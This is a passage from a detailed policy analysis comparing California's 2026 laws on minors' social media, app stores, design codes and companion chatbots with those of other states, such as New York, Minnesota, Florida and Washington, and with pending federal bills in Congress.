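Minnesota families, however, can sue without waiting for a public official to act. They have three years after they learn of a violation, and that period doesn't start until the child turns 18. If a platform lets a child keep an account without valid parental consent, the account contract is void, including any clause sending disputes to private arbitration. California's law is the bigger threat to companies if its Attorney General brings cases, but Minnesota's is the bigger threat if public officials do little.

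Overall, Minnesota's law is stricter than AB 1709 for children under 16. It bans every feature that AB 1709 bans by name, plus four more, and gives parents a veto over the account. California's law starts six months earlier, requires age checks sooner and carries a higher maximum penalty, but these differences matter less than what each law lets a child use. California's Attorney General could narrow the gap by adding features to the ban.

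Idaho may be another close rival. AVPA's *State laws for social media* (2026), a tracker from the trade body for age-verification companies, lists Idaho's HB 542 as the Stop Harms from Addictive Social Media Act, effective 1 July 2026. Minnesota's statute has the heading "Stop harms from addictive social media", so the two laws probably share a model bill. If Idaho's text is as broad as Minnesota's, Idaho had a stricter feature ban in force six months before California's. The shared name doesn't prove this, because legislators often change a model bill before passing it.

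### Florida's ban on accounts

Florida's HB 3, passed in 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on the platforms it covers. Children aged 14 and 15 need a parent's consent, and the parent can later have the account closed. The law applies to social media with addictive features, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026).

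Florida's ban is stricter than AB 1709 for a 13-year-old. Under AB 1709, a company can serve her by turning off two features on her account. That probably wouldn't be enough in Florida, because the ban depends on the kind of platform, not the version she sees.

The difference is narrower than it sounds, though, because most large platforms' terms already exclude children under 13, so Florida's absolute ban raises their minimum age by only one year. At 14 and 15, California is stricter about personalised feeds. A Florida parent can allow a teenager to use the ordinary app, including the personalised feed, which a California parent can't authorise.

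Florida's law is also in force. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued to stop it. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025, but the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, put the injunction on hold. On 14 October 2026, the court threw out the injunction and found the law likely constitutional (Rohrer, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s social media law*).

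The judges based their ruling partly on the view that HB 3 doesn't single out particular content. "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected," they wrote, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). The ruling covered only the injunction, so the companies could still win the case. NetChoice told reporters it was evaluating its options. Florida's attorney general had already promised to enforce the law aggressively, Loeb & Loeb noted in June.

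The same court also rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's restrictions on under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). A judge had blocked that law in June 2025, days before it was due to take effect.

### States that leave the decision to parents

Tennessee, Mississippi and Nebraska require a parent's consent before anyone under 18 opens an account. Ohio and Georgia require it only for those under 16. These laws generally require an age check at sign-up, which stops a child sooner than Minnesota's estimate does but also applies to adults.

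Several states also impose duties on platforms that continue after a parent consents. Nebraska requires platforms to give parents tools to monitor the account. Ohio requires them to confirm the consent to the parent in writing, and to end the child's access within 30 days if the parent withdraws it. Mississippi requires platforms to develop strategies to prevent or reduce minors' exposure to harmful material, which neither AB 1709 nor AB 2246 does.

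Courts have treated these laws very differently:

- A federal judge blocked Mississippi's law in June 2025, but an appeals court put the order on hold a month later. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, so the state can enforce the law while the case continues.
- In Tennessee, a judge refused to block the law at all, and NetChoice appealed.
- Ohio lost in the trial court, which issued a permanent injunction in April 2025. The Sixth Circuit lifted it on 18 June 2026, as ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reported. NetChoice then asked the full court to rehear the case.
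- NetChoice sued over Nebraska's law in May 2026, before it started on 1 July. By August a court had blocked part of it.

All five laws are looser than AB 1709 on parental override. Once a parent agrees, the laws do not restrict the personalised feed or autoplay. They are therefore strict only while the parent refuses, and a persistent 15-year-old may need to persuade only one parent.

Virginia's SB 854 instead limits under-16s to one hour of social media a day unless a parent agrees to more, with civil penalties for violations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a federal judge blocked it about eight weeks later. In August a divided appeals court refused to let Virginia enforce it during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reported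 that one judge told the state's lawyer at a hearing on 28 October that the limit had a "big brother atmosphere". The judge seemed inclined to keep the injunction.

If Virginia's law survived, it would be stricter than California's for a child who uses social media heavily and whose parents won't raise the time limit. California's SB 976 sets a default limit of one hour a day only on addictive feeds, so the child could still spend six hours a day on a plain feed. Virginia's limit covers the whole service, whatever kind of feed it uses.

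Courts have also blocked other strict-sounding laws, at least for now: three Arkansas laws, Louisiana's age-check and consent law, two Utah laws (one of which would let families sue over a child's mental health problems), and Colorado's requirement that platforms show under-18s a warning every 30 minutes. California's AB 56 waits three hours before repeating its warning. Some of the blocked laws might be stricter than AB 1709 on paper, but companies don't have to obey them while they are blocked.

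### New York follows California's earlier law

New York's SAFE for Kids Act works much like California's SB 976. A platform may not provide an addictive feed unless a parent has consented or the platform has used "commercially reasonable" methods to determine that the user is not a minor. It also needs a parent's consent to send minors notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m.

New York's law depended on regulations from the state's attorney general, who proposed them in September 2025 and released the final version on 28 July 2026. It takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to AVPA. By then, California parents will no longer be able to approve a personalised feed for a 15-year-old, as New York parents will. The two states will treat 16- and 17-year-olds' feeds almost identically.

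### App stores

California is looser than several states on app downloads, because under its Digital Age Assurance Act a parent only has to give the child's age. Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify each user's age category and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads or buys an app or makes a purchase inside one. If an app changes significantly, the store must get consent again before the child can keep using it.

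Under the Texas law, a 15-year-old in Houston needs a parent's approval to download a calculator as well as a social media app. But the law controls only the download, not what an app shows her after a parent approves it. She may therefore find it harder to download an app than she would in California, but face fewer restrictions when using it.

A judge blocked the Texas law before its planned start on 1 January 2026. An appeals court later suspended that order, and on 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, so Texas can enforce the law during the appeal.

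| State | Does a parent have to approve downloads? | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes | In force during the appeal |
| Alabama | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Yes | 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana | Yes | 1 July 2027 |
| California | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | No | 1 July 2028 |

Utah's law was due to start in May 2026, and CCIA sued. The legislature then removed the state's power to enforce the law and left enforcement to private lawsuits, and the two sides agreed to end the case. Utah also postponed most of the law by a year. The law may still worry companies because many more people can now sue. Alabama's law and the amended Utah law cover both existing and new accounts.

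Illinois has requirements similar to California's and Colorado's. All three ask less of parents than Texas does.

### Design codes

California wrote its design code in 2022, but other states now have stronger versions. In the summer of 2026, Mayer Brown counted five states with a separate design code: California, Maryland, Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina. Connecticut, Colorado and Montana have comparable duties in their general privacy laws.

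Vermont's code, which starts on 1 January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable care that their services don't cause minors foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use, or discriminate against them. California's AB 2246 covers only companies that count as businesses under the state's consumer privacy law, whereas Vermont's code sets no minimum size. The law firm Loeb & Loeb thought Vermont's code might apply even where only 2% of a service's audience is under 18. "Emotional distress" is also a broad term, so companies could find it hard to predict which designs would break the rule.

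South Carolina's code has been in force since 5 February 2026. It requires reasonable care in design and in the use of minors' data, and was the first such code to require yearly independent audits that the public can read, according to Inside Privacy. AB 2246 requires no audits. NetChoice sued four days after the South Carolina code took effect, but no court had blocked it by June.

Nebraska's general privacy law still requires companies to assess the risks of their data practices in writing, which California's new code no longer does. Nebraska's code originally covered only companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The legislature removed that condition in 2026, so the code covered far more companies from 17 July.

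Maryland's code, in force since October 2024, limits how companies collect and share children's data and bans manipulative designs. A lawsuit continues, but the surveys list no injunction. California has a weaker claim to being the strictest on this subject than it had in 2022, although AB 2246 carries substantial penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation.

### Massachusetts could go further

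Massachusetts may soon pass a law that combines Florida's approach with California's. Its House voted in April 2026 to limit young children's access to social media. In July its Senate voted to block addictive features for minors rather than adopt the House's complete ban for under-14s, according to Funk (2026), in *Massachusetts Senate Votes To Block ‘Addictive’ Social Media Features for Minors*.

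Negotiators from the two houses of the Massachusetts legislature reached a preliminary agreement on the night of 30 November, Castellani (2026) reported in *School cellphone, social media regulations move closer to becoming Mass. law*. It would bar platforms from subjecting minors to addictive features and bar addictive platforms from letting under-14s hold accounts, according to WHDH's *Massachusetts lawmakers reach preliminary agreement for statewide school cellphone ban* (2026). On 1 December committee members were still finalising the wording.

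If "minors" means everyone under 18 and parents can't waive the feature ban, Massachusetts would restrict both accounts and features more tightly than California. The definition of an addictive feature will matter just as much, because a narrow one could leave most apps unchanged.

*Reports suggest MA lawmakers came out of closed door negotiations* (2026), a statement from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, attacked the agreement before the text was public. The group's director, Evan Greer, argued that platforms can't keep under-14s from creating accounts unless every user uploads a government ID or submits to a face scan. That claim is too strong, because California relies mainly on an age entered on the phone, and Minnesota on a birth date and a later age estimate. But both methods let through some children who lie, so Greer has a point about any ban that has to work reliably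 at sign-up. Massachusetts can avoid checking everyone's ID only if its legislators accept that some children will get through there too.

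## Do other states restrict chatbots for minors more tightly?

New York does in most respects. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companies from giving users under 18 twelve kinds of chatbot feature, and parents can't waive the ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of SB 1119, California's companion chatbot law. But it doesn't require time limits, parental controls or outside audits, and families can't sue under it. No state bars minors from companion chatbots altogether.

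Hochul signed New York's chatbot law 48 days after Newsom signed SB 1119, so the claim that SB 1119 is the country's strictest chatbot law is harder to defend now than it was in September. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calling the New York law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country". Steyer's group had campaigned for the New York bill, so it had reason to praise it. But the group also co-wrote the ballot initiative on which SB 1119 builds, and it didn't have to say which state's law was stronger.

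### The laws, state by state

At least 13 states, including California, have passed chatbot laws. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven as of June 2026. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer group Public Citizen, adds Tennessee, which has two. *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (Intelligibberish, 2026) mentions a Utah law on mental health chatbots. By June, Hawaii's legislature had also sent a bill to its governor, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

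The table covers the states other than California and New York. The reminder intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| State | How often the chatbot must remind a minor that it is AI | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | Every hour | Restricts simulated romance and requests for gifts; crisis protocol also covers eating disorders |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Every hour | Unusually wide definition; crisis protocol also covers threats to others |
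| Oregon, SB 1546 | Every three hours | Companies must prevent simulated romance and emotional dependence |
| Colorado, HB 1263 | Every three hours | No points or rewards that encourage minors to keep using the chatbot |
| Georgia, SB 540 | Every three hours | Restricts some manipulative features; crisis protocol also covers eating disorders |
| Nebraska, LB 525, and Idaho, S 1297 | Every three hours | Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's |
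| Iowa, SF 2417 | Every three hours | Protects minors only from what Public Citizen calls "extreme harms" |
| Rhode Island | Every three hours | Crisis protocol also covers threats to others |
| Tennessee, two laws | None listed | One makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative |
| Utah, HB 452 | None listed | Covers only mental health chatbots |

Some of these rules are tighter than California's. Colorado bans rewards for engagement, according to The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026), and SB 1119 doesn't mention them. Connecticut defines an AI companion as any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). That would include many chatbots that aren't able to meet a person's social needs. The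 hourly reminders in Washington and Connecticut are less strict than SB 1119's default, which ends a child's session after an hour.

Washington arguably had the strictest chatbot rules for minors before New York's law or California's SB 1119. The law firm BakerHostetler thought Washington's law created "the strongest protections" for minors and the public among the four states that then had similar laws (BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). California had only SB 243 at that point.

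State chatbot laws and proposals fall into three broad kinds. Some require notices and a suicide protocol. Others regulate how companies design chatbots for children, sometimes with parental controls. A few proposals would keep children off chatbots altogether. New York has passed a law of each kind, although its limit on access is only partial and parents can undo it.

### Notices and a suicide protocol

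New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking emotional questions the user didn't invite, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service bots, workplace systems and tools mainly for research or technical help, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

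The company must tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't talking to a human, and remind them at least every three hours as the conversation continues. It needn't give this opening notice more than once a day. It must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. These duties apply to users of every age, so the company doesn't need to find out who is a child.

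New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day of violation, and the money goes to suicide prevention (New York State Senate's *Enforcement*), whereas California's SB 243 also lets injured people sue. New York's narrow definition is a bigger weakness, because a company could probably escape the law by keeping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings.

### Design rules

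The law Hochul signed in October closes that gap. Its text, in New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT clearly qualifies, whether or not it can meet a user's social needs.

SB 1119 requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of behaviour, while New York makes it unlawful to provide the features on its list. The two lists overlap, but New York's is much broader on several points.

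| What the chatbot does with a minor | New York | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | Banned | Reasonable measures against it |
| Encourages self-harm, drug use or disordered eating | Banned | Reasonable measures against it |
| Flatters the user | Banned | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery |
| Gives a personal opinion | Banned | Allowed |
| Asks about the user's feelings unprompted | Banned | Allowed, unless it encourages emotional reliance |
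| Uses health or personal details from an earlier session | Banned | Off by default under 16; allowed with safeguards at 16 and 17 |
| Encourages harm to others | Not on the list | Reasonable measures against it |
| Asks for gifts or discourages breaks | Not on the list | Reasonable measures against it |

New York's attorney general can expand the list of unsafe chatbot features to include others that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The omission of harm to others is odd because the bill's first version included it (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026).

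The law bans "design features" that generate forbidden outputs, so a company accused of breaking it will probably argue over the word "feature". The company could claim that one flattering reply was a malfunction, not part of the design. The attorney general would answer that the definition applies "at any point" in a conversation. If courts agree with the attorney general, a company could break the law despite careful testing. AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have created the same problem in California.

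New York's rule on memory goes furthest beyond SB 1119. A chatbot can't use what a 17-year-old told it about her health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours ago, even if her parents want it to. The rule has no exception for safety, so if a girl mentions an eating disorder on Monday, the chatbot apparently can't use that information on Tuesday to avoid giving her diet tips, whereas it could under SB 1119.

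In practice, the law also requires companies to check users' ages. A company may provide the listed features only to users it has determined to be adults, using methods allowed under the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive feeds. Until rules on those methods take effect, a company may rely on a user's stated age only if the user says they are a minor. The company must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information immediately after the check. A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the restricted version, but then the chatbot couldn't offer opinions to adults either.

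Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also seek damages and ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The January draft would have let injured people sue too. If a chatbot encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user then did it, the court would have presumed the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed both the right to sue and the presumption.

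### Denying access

Public Citizen's tracker describes only one bill as preventing minors from accessing chatbots, Minnesota's HF 1991, which failed in 2026. The tracker had nearly 90 entries in June, so legislators have mostly preferred approaches other than a ban.

New York's Safe by Design Act, which the legislature passed with the state budget in May 2026, comes closest. From 1 January 2027, it requires certain platforms to switch off built-in AI companions for everyone under 18 unless a parent turns them on. Because of that exception, Public Citizen's label, a "ban on companions for minors on social media platforms", is too strong.

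The Act covers services that let users create profiles and message each other privately, and that also let them post media or play games with in-game purchases. It uses the 2025 definition of an AI companion but exempts game characters that stay within the game and don't draw players into talking about their real lives (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*).

Suppose that a 15-year-old in Buffalo uses a social media app with a built-in companion:

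1. The app must check her age before it lets her use the companion, and it can't rely on what she says, according to New York State Senate's *Privacy by default and parental approvals* (2026).
2. Once the check shows that she is under 18, the companion stays off.
3. If she asks for it, the app must notify her parent and explain that New York law requires the default setting.
4. Her parent can allow the companion without changing her other privacy settings.

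The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*). The Act doesn't cover chatbots whose users can't message each other. So the girl could still open a separate companion app, where the ban on unsafe features would apply.

California's SB 1119 sets the opposite default, leaving chatbots on for children under 16 unless their parents turn them off. A child whose parents never look at the settings therefore has a companion chatbot on social media in California but not in New York.

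New York may also soon have stricter rules than California on AI toys. Its legislature passed a five-year moratorium on them in June 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. If Governor Hochul signs the bill, the moratorium would last a year longer than California's under SB 867.

### New York and California on the six tests

| Test | California, SB 1119 | New York, unsafe features law | New York, Safe by Design Act |
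|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | Under 18, with looser rules at 16 and 17 | Under 18 | Under 18 |
| Type of rule | Design duties, time limits, risk assessments and audits | Ban on features | Companion off by default |
| Can a parent lift it? | Settings yes; behaviour rules no | No | Yes |
| Age checks | Phone's age signal, then the SB 976 test, or treat everyone as a child | Age check, or treat everyone as a child | Age check before anyone uses the companion |
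| Penalties, and who can sue | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; injured families can claim damages | Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation | Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 per violation |
| Start | Age checks in January 2027, most other duties in July | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

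New York has stricter rules on what a chatbot may output, what information it may store and how companies check ages. California, unlike New York, limits how long a child can use a chatbot. It also requires companies to assess risks in advance and bring in auditors.

California's strongest advantage is that families can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's ban, so if that office has other priorities, a New York family has to rely on ordinary lawsuits such as negligence claims. States can also sue under general consumer protection laws, and Levy reported that eight sued OpenAI that way in October 2026.

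On balance, New York's rules are stricter, mainly because a company can't satisfy them by showing that it made a reasonable effort. That judgment depends on how the attorney general enforces the vaguer bans, which nobody will know before 2027.

### Three products in three states

Washington is a useful third case because its law resembles California's earlier one. It defines a companion in similar terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table shows what a 15-year-old would get from each product once all the laws are in force.

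| Product | California | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | Very probably covered. Two hours a day and limited memory, unless a parent changes the settings | Covered. No opinions, flattery or personal details from earlier sessions, but no time limit | Probably covered. Hourly reminders and limits on manipulation |
| Role-play app with fictional characters | Covered. The company must try to prevent romance and claims to be human | Covered. Characters can't suggest that they are human, alive or have feelings | Covered. Hourly reminders, and limits on romance and requests for gifts |
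| School tutor | Covered if it can meet a pupil's social needs | Probably covered, even if it only teaches fractions | Probably covered only if it can keep up a human-like relationship |

A ban on features can come close to a ban on the product. The role-play app could perhaps offer a 15-year-old in New York an emotionless robot character, but probably not a pirate, so its maker may decide to exclude minors.

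A school tutor is the hardest case to defend under New York's law, which bars a chatbot from implying that it has a "professional relationship" with a minor or the role of an authority figure. A tutor more or less has to do that. Praise such as "Brilliant work!" might also count as flattery. If a pupil mentions her dyslexia, the tutor might not be able to use that information the next day, though it probably could if the school had entered it. The law has no exemption for education as such, but the maker might try to use the one for tools that give only research or technical assistance and can't respond on other topics.

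### What industry and campaigners say

Business groups made much the same complaint. In a memo on an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State objected that the definition covered homework tools, language-learning apps and customer service bots (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported the council's warning that the bill would "effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools". Legislators dropped a clause that would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I". The signed law also exempts customer service bots that can't discuss anything else, but the complaint about homework tools still applies.

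CCIA, the technology trade group, asked Hochul for a veto on 1 July and pointed out that one state's rules on digital services can affect the group's members nationwide (CCIA 2026). A company with a single chatbot for the whole country could find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. It could also build separate versions, or block minors in the states with the strictest rules.

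In June 2026, MultiState observed that states were moving towards a consensus on chatbots, with similar notices and crisis protocols. California and New York have since taken different approaches, so the usual objection to a patchwork of state rules, which was fairly weak in early 2026, is now stronger. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states could use either approach as a model in 2027. She also said several of New York's categories were broad or undefined, which raised questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

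Child-safety groups mostly see the differences as a chance for one state to outdo another. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners endorsed New York's bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. Its director, Sacha Haworth, praised the bill because the industry it regulates hadn't written it, and urged Hochul to sign it unchanged. It would be harder to praise SB 1119 for that reason, since OpenAI and other companies helped to negotiate it. In Colorado, though, some advocates of tight rules objected to the final version of HB 1263, the Miami Herald reported.

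### Lawsuits

No company or trade group appears to have challenged a state's chatbot law for minors in court by early December 2026. NetChoice, the trade group behind many of the social media cases, has recently sued over other kinds of laws. It sued New York in November over its social media warning labels (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It also sued over the SAFE for Kids Act and brought a case in Vermont (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

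Legal challenges may still come. The toughest chatbot rules haven't taken effect yet, and New York's ban offers more grounds for a lawsuit than a requirement to show a notice every three hours. A successful challenge to the SAFE for Kids Act could also disrupt the chatbot law, which relies on that Act's rules for checking ages.

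## What has Congress proposed, and would it override state law?

The main children's bills in Congress would leave almost all of California's package in force. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which would override state laws only where they conflict with it and would let states protect minors further. A Senate committee approved a rival package on 5 August. Neither appears to have advanced since. SB 1119, the companion chatbot law, is more at risk from a separate federal AI law that the White House has been seeking.

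AB 1709 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the current Congress ends two days later. Any bill it hasn't passed by then dies, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### What federal law already requires

The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to websites and apps for young children, and to others whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Most large platforms avoid this duty by setting their minimum age at 13. Because COPPA regulates data rather than product design, it doesn't stop a company from giving a 13-year-old a personalised feed or a chatbot that flirts.

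The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces COPPA and tightened the COPPA rule in 2025. A company now needs separate consent to share a child's data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service. The FTC said sharing data to train AI isn't integral.

COPPA also bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has read that word narrowly, allowing states to forbid the same conduct that COPPA forbids and to let families sue over it.

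The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. California's AB 1946 sets the same 48-hour deadline for child sexual abuse material but also lets the person depicted sue.

### What the House passed

The KIDS Act combines about a dozen bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in March on a party-line vote, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In June the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new text. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which it exceeded by 11 votes.

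Its main part is a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which covers social media users under 17. Platforms would need "reasonable policies" on four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other age-restricted products such as alcohol and gambling, and financial deception. They would also need a yearly independent audit, which AB 1709 doesn't require. These details come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), a draft dated a week before the vote. Guthrie and Pallone changed some provisions afterwards.

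The sponsor's summary, Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, states that platforms may not give minors a personalised feed by default. In a state with no feed law of its own, a 15-year-old who opened a video app would find the personalised feed switched off. Under the draft she could switch it back on without asking a parent, but AB 1709 gives neither her nor her parents that choice.

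The House bill covers more features than AB 1709 but restricts them less. Its list of "design features" includes endless scrolling, notifications, badges and filters that alter a user's appearance. Platforms would have to let minors limit the features that encourage compulsive use, and set those limits to the most protective level by default. But the draft defines compulsive use as use that substantially limits a "major life activity", a phrase from disability law, and a company could argue that very few teenagers meet that definition.

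The chatbot rules are close to those California adopted in 2025 and has since replaced. Under the draft, a company would have to:

- tell a minor that the chatbot is AI, at the first interaction and whenever the minor asks
- show crisis resources when the minor raises suicide
- have policies to ensure that the chatbot advises a break after three hours of continuous use
- stop the chatbot from falsely stating that it is a licensed professional
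- have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

SB 1119 requires risk assessments and outside audits, and chatbots must end conversations after one hour by default. Roll Call reported that the House bill would require parental controls for chatbots, but the draft's chatbot title contains no such requirement. The federal rules are broader in one respect, because they cover nearly any consumer chatbot, whether or not it can meet a user's social needs.

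Most of these duties apply only if a company knows or "should have known" that a user is a minor. A court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). California's age signals would make it easier to prove that a company should have known a user was a minor.

### The Senate's duty of care

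The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the bill stalled in the House, according to The Washington Times (2026). The current Senate bill would impose a duty of care on platforms. They would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent certain harms to minors when they create and introduce design features, according to the Congressional Research Service. These harms include eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

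Suppose a 14-year-old watches dieting videos on an app, and its feed then shows her more and more extreme ones. Eating disorders aren't among the four harms in the House draft, so the company could comply with that part of the draft without changing the feed. The draft also states that its list of harms does not "impose a duty of care". Under the Senate bill, however, the FTC could ask whether a careful company would have designed the feed that way.

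California's AB 2, which covers negligent social media companies, is similar, but it helps a family only after an injury, while the duty in the Senate bill would apply before one. AB 2246, the new design code, is closer to the Senate bill because it requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, though it does not require them to keep children away from any piece of media.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and related bills on 5 August and sent KOSA to the full Senate, Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported four bills in total. The package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum (2026) in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules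 Advance in US Senate*. SB 1119's linked parent accounts serve much the same purpose.

Both houses must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and a compromise looks difficult. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who co-wrote KOSA, said the revised House version was "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

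### Other bills

| Bill | Main requirements | Closest California law | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA 2.0 | Extends COPPA to teenagers under 17 and bans targeted advertising to minors | AB 2246, and SB 1119's advertising rules | The Senate passed one version; the House passed another inside the KIDS Act |
| Kids Off Social Media Act | No accounts under 13; no personalised recommendations under 17 | AB 1709 | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in February 2025 |
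| App Store Accountability Act | App stores verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | Digital Age Assurance Act | House committee approved it; not in the KIDS Act |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for under-18s; age checks for chatbot users | SB 1119 | Introduced in the Senate in October 2025; not in the KIDS Act |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Safety, privacy and parental controls for chatbots | SB 1119 | Introduced in the Senate in June 2026 |
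| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no chatbots that encourage self-harm or romance with children | SB 1119 | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 |

The Kids Off Social Media Act is the closest federal match for AB 1709, and it is stricter. It would extend the ban on personalised recommendations to 16-year-olds, make no exception for parental consent, and close the accounts of children under 13. If it passed, a stricter rule would apply in every state, so it would hardly matter whether AB 1709 is now the country's strictest feed law.

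The GUARD Act, from Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, goes further than any state's chatbot law. As introduced, it would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to check every chatbot user's age by a more reliable method than a typed birth date. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The ban covers systems designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction, whereas SB 1119's coverage depends only on what a system is capable of. The federal ban might therefore not apply to ChatGPT, although the age checks would. Both would probably apply to a role-play app.

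The two newer chatbot bills are closer to SB 1119. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) described the SAFE KIDS Act, by Republican John Curtis and California Democrat Adam Schiff, as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. The bill by Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures to prevent both.

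The App Store Accountability Act resembles Texas's app store law. *Congress advances bills to protect kids online*, a news digest from The Gentle Light, reports that the House committee advanced the bill alongside the KIDS Act. However, the table of contents of the package the House passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lists no app store title.

### Floors, ceilings and "relates to"

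When Congress passes a law, it can decide how far that law overrides state laws on the same subject. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption, and its scope can depend on a few words in the bill.

The KIDS Act sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. The June draft would preempt a state law "only to the extent that such law, rule, or regulation conflicts" with the federal one, and it lets states enforce laws that provide "greater protection to minors". The draft repeated this clause in several titles, while the version that passed has a single section on state laws for the whole Act. The Congressional Research Service described that version in the same terms and added that it expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. The Act should therefore not override AB 2, which rests on ordinary negligence.

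A ceiling would let states match the federal rule but not exceed it. The third kind of clause is the broadest. A December 2025 House draft of KOSA would have barred states from enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court has interpreted the same words broadly in federal pension law, applying them to state laws with "a connection with or reference to" a pension plan.

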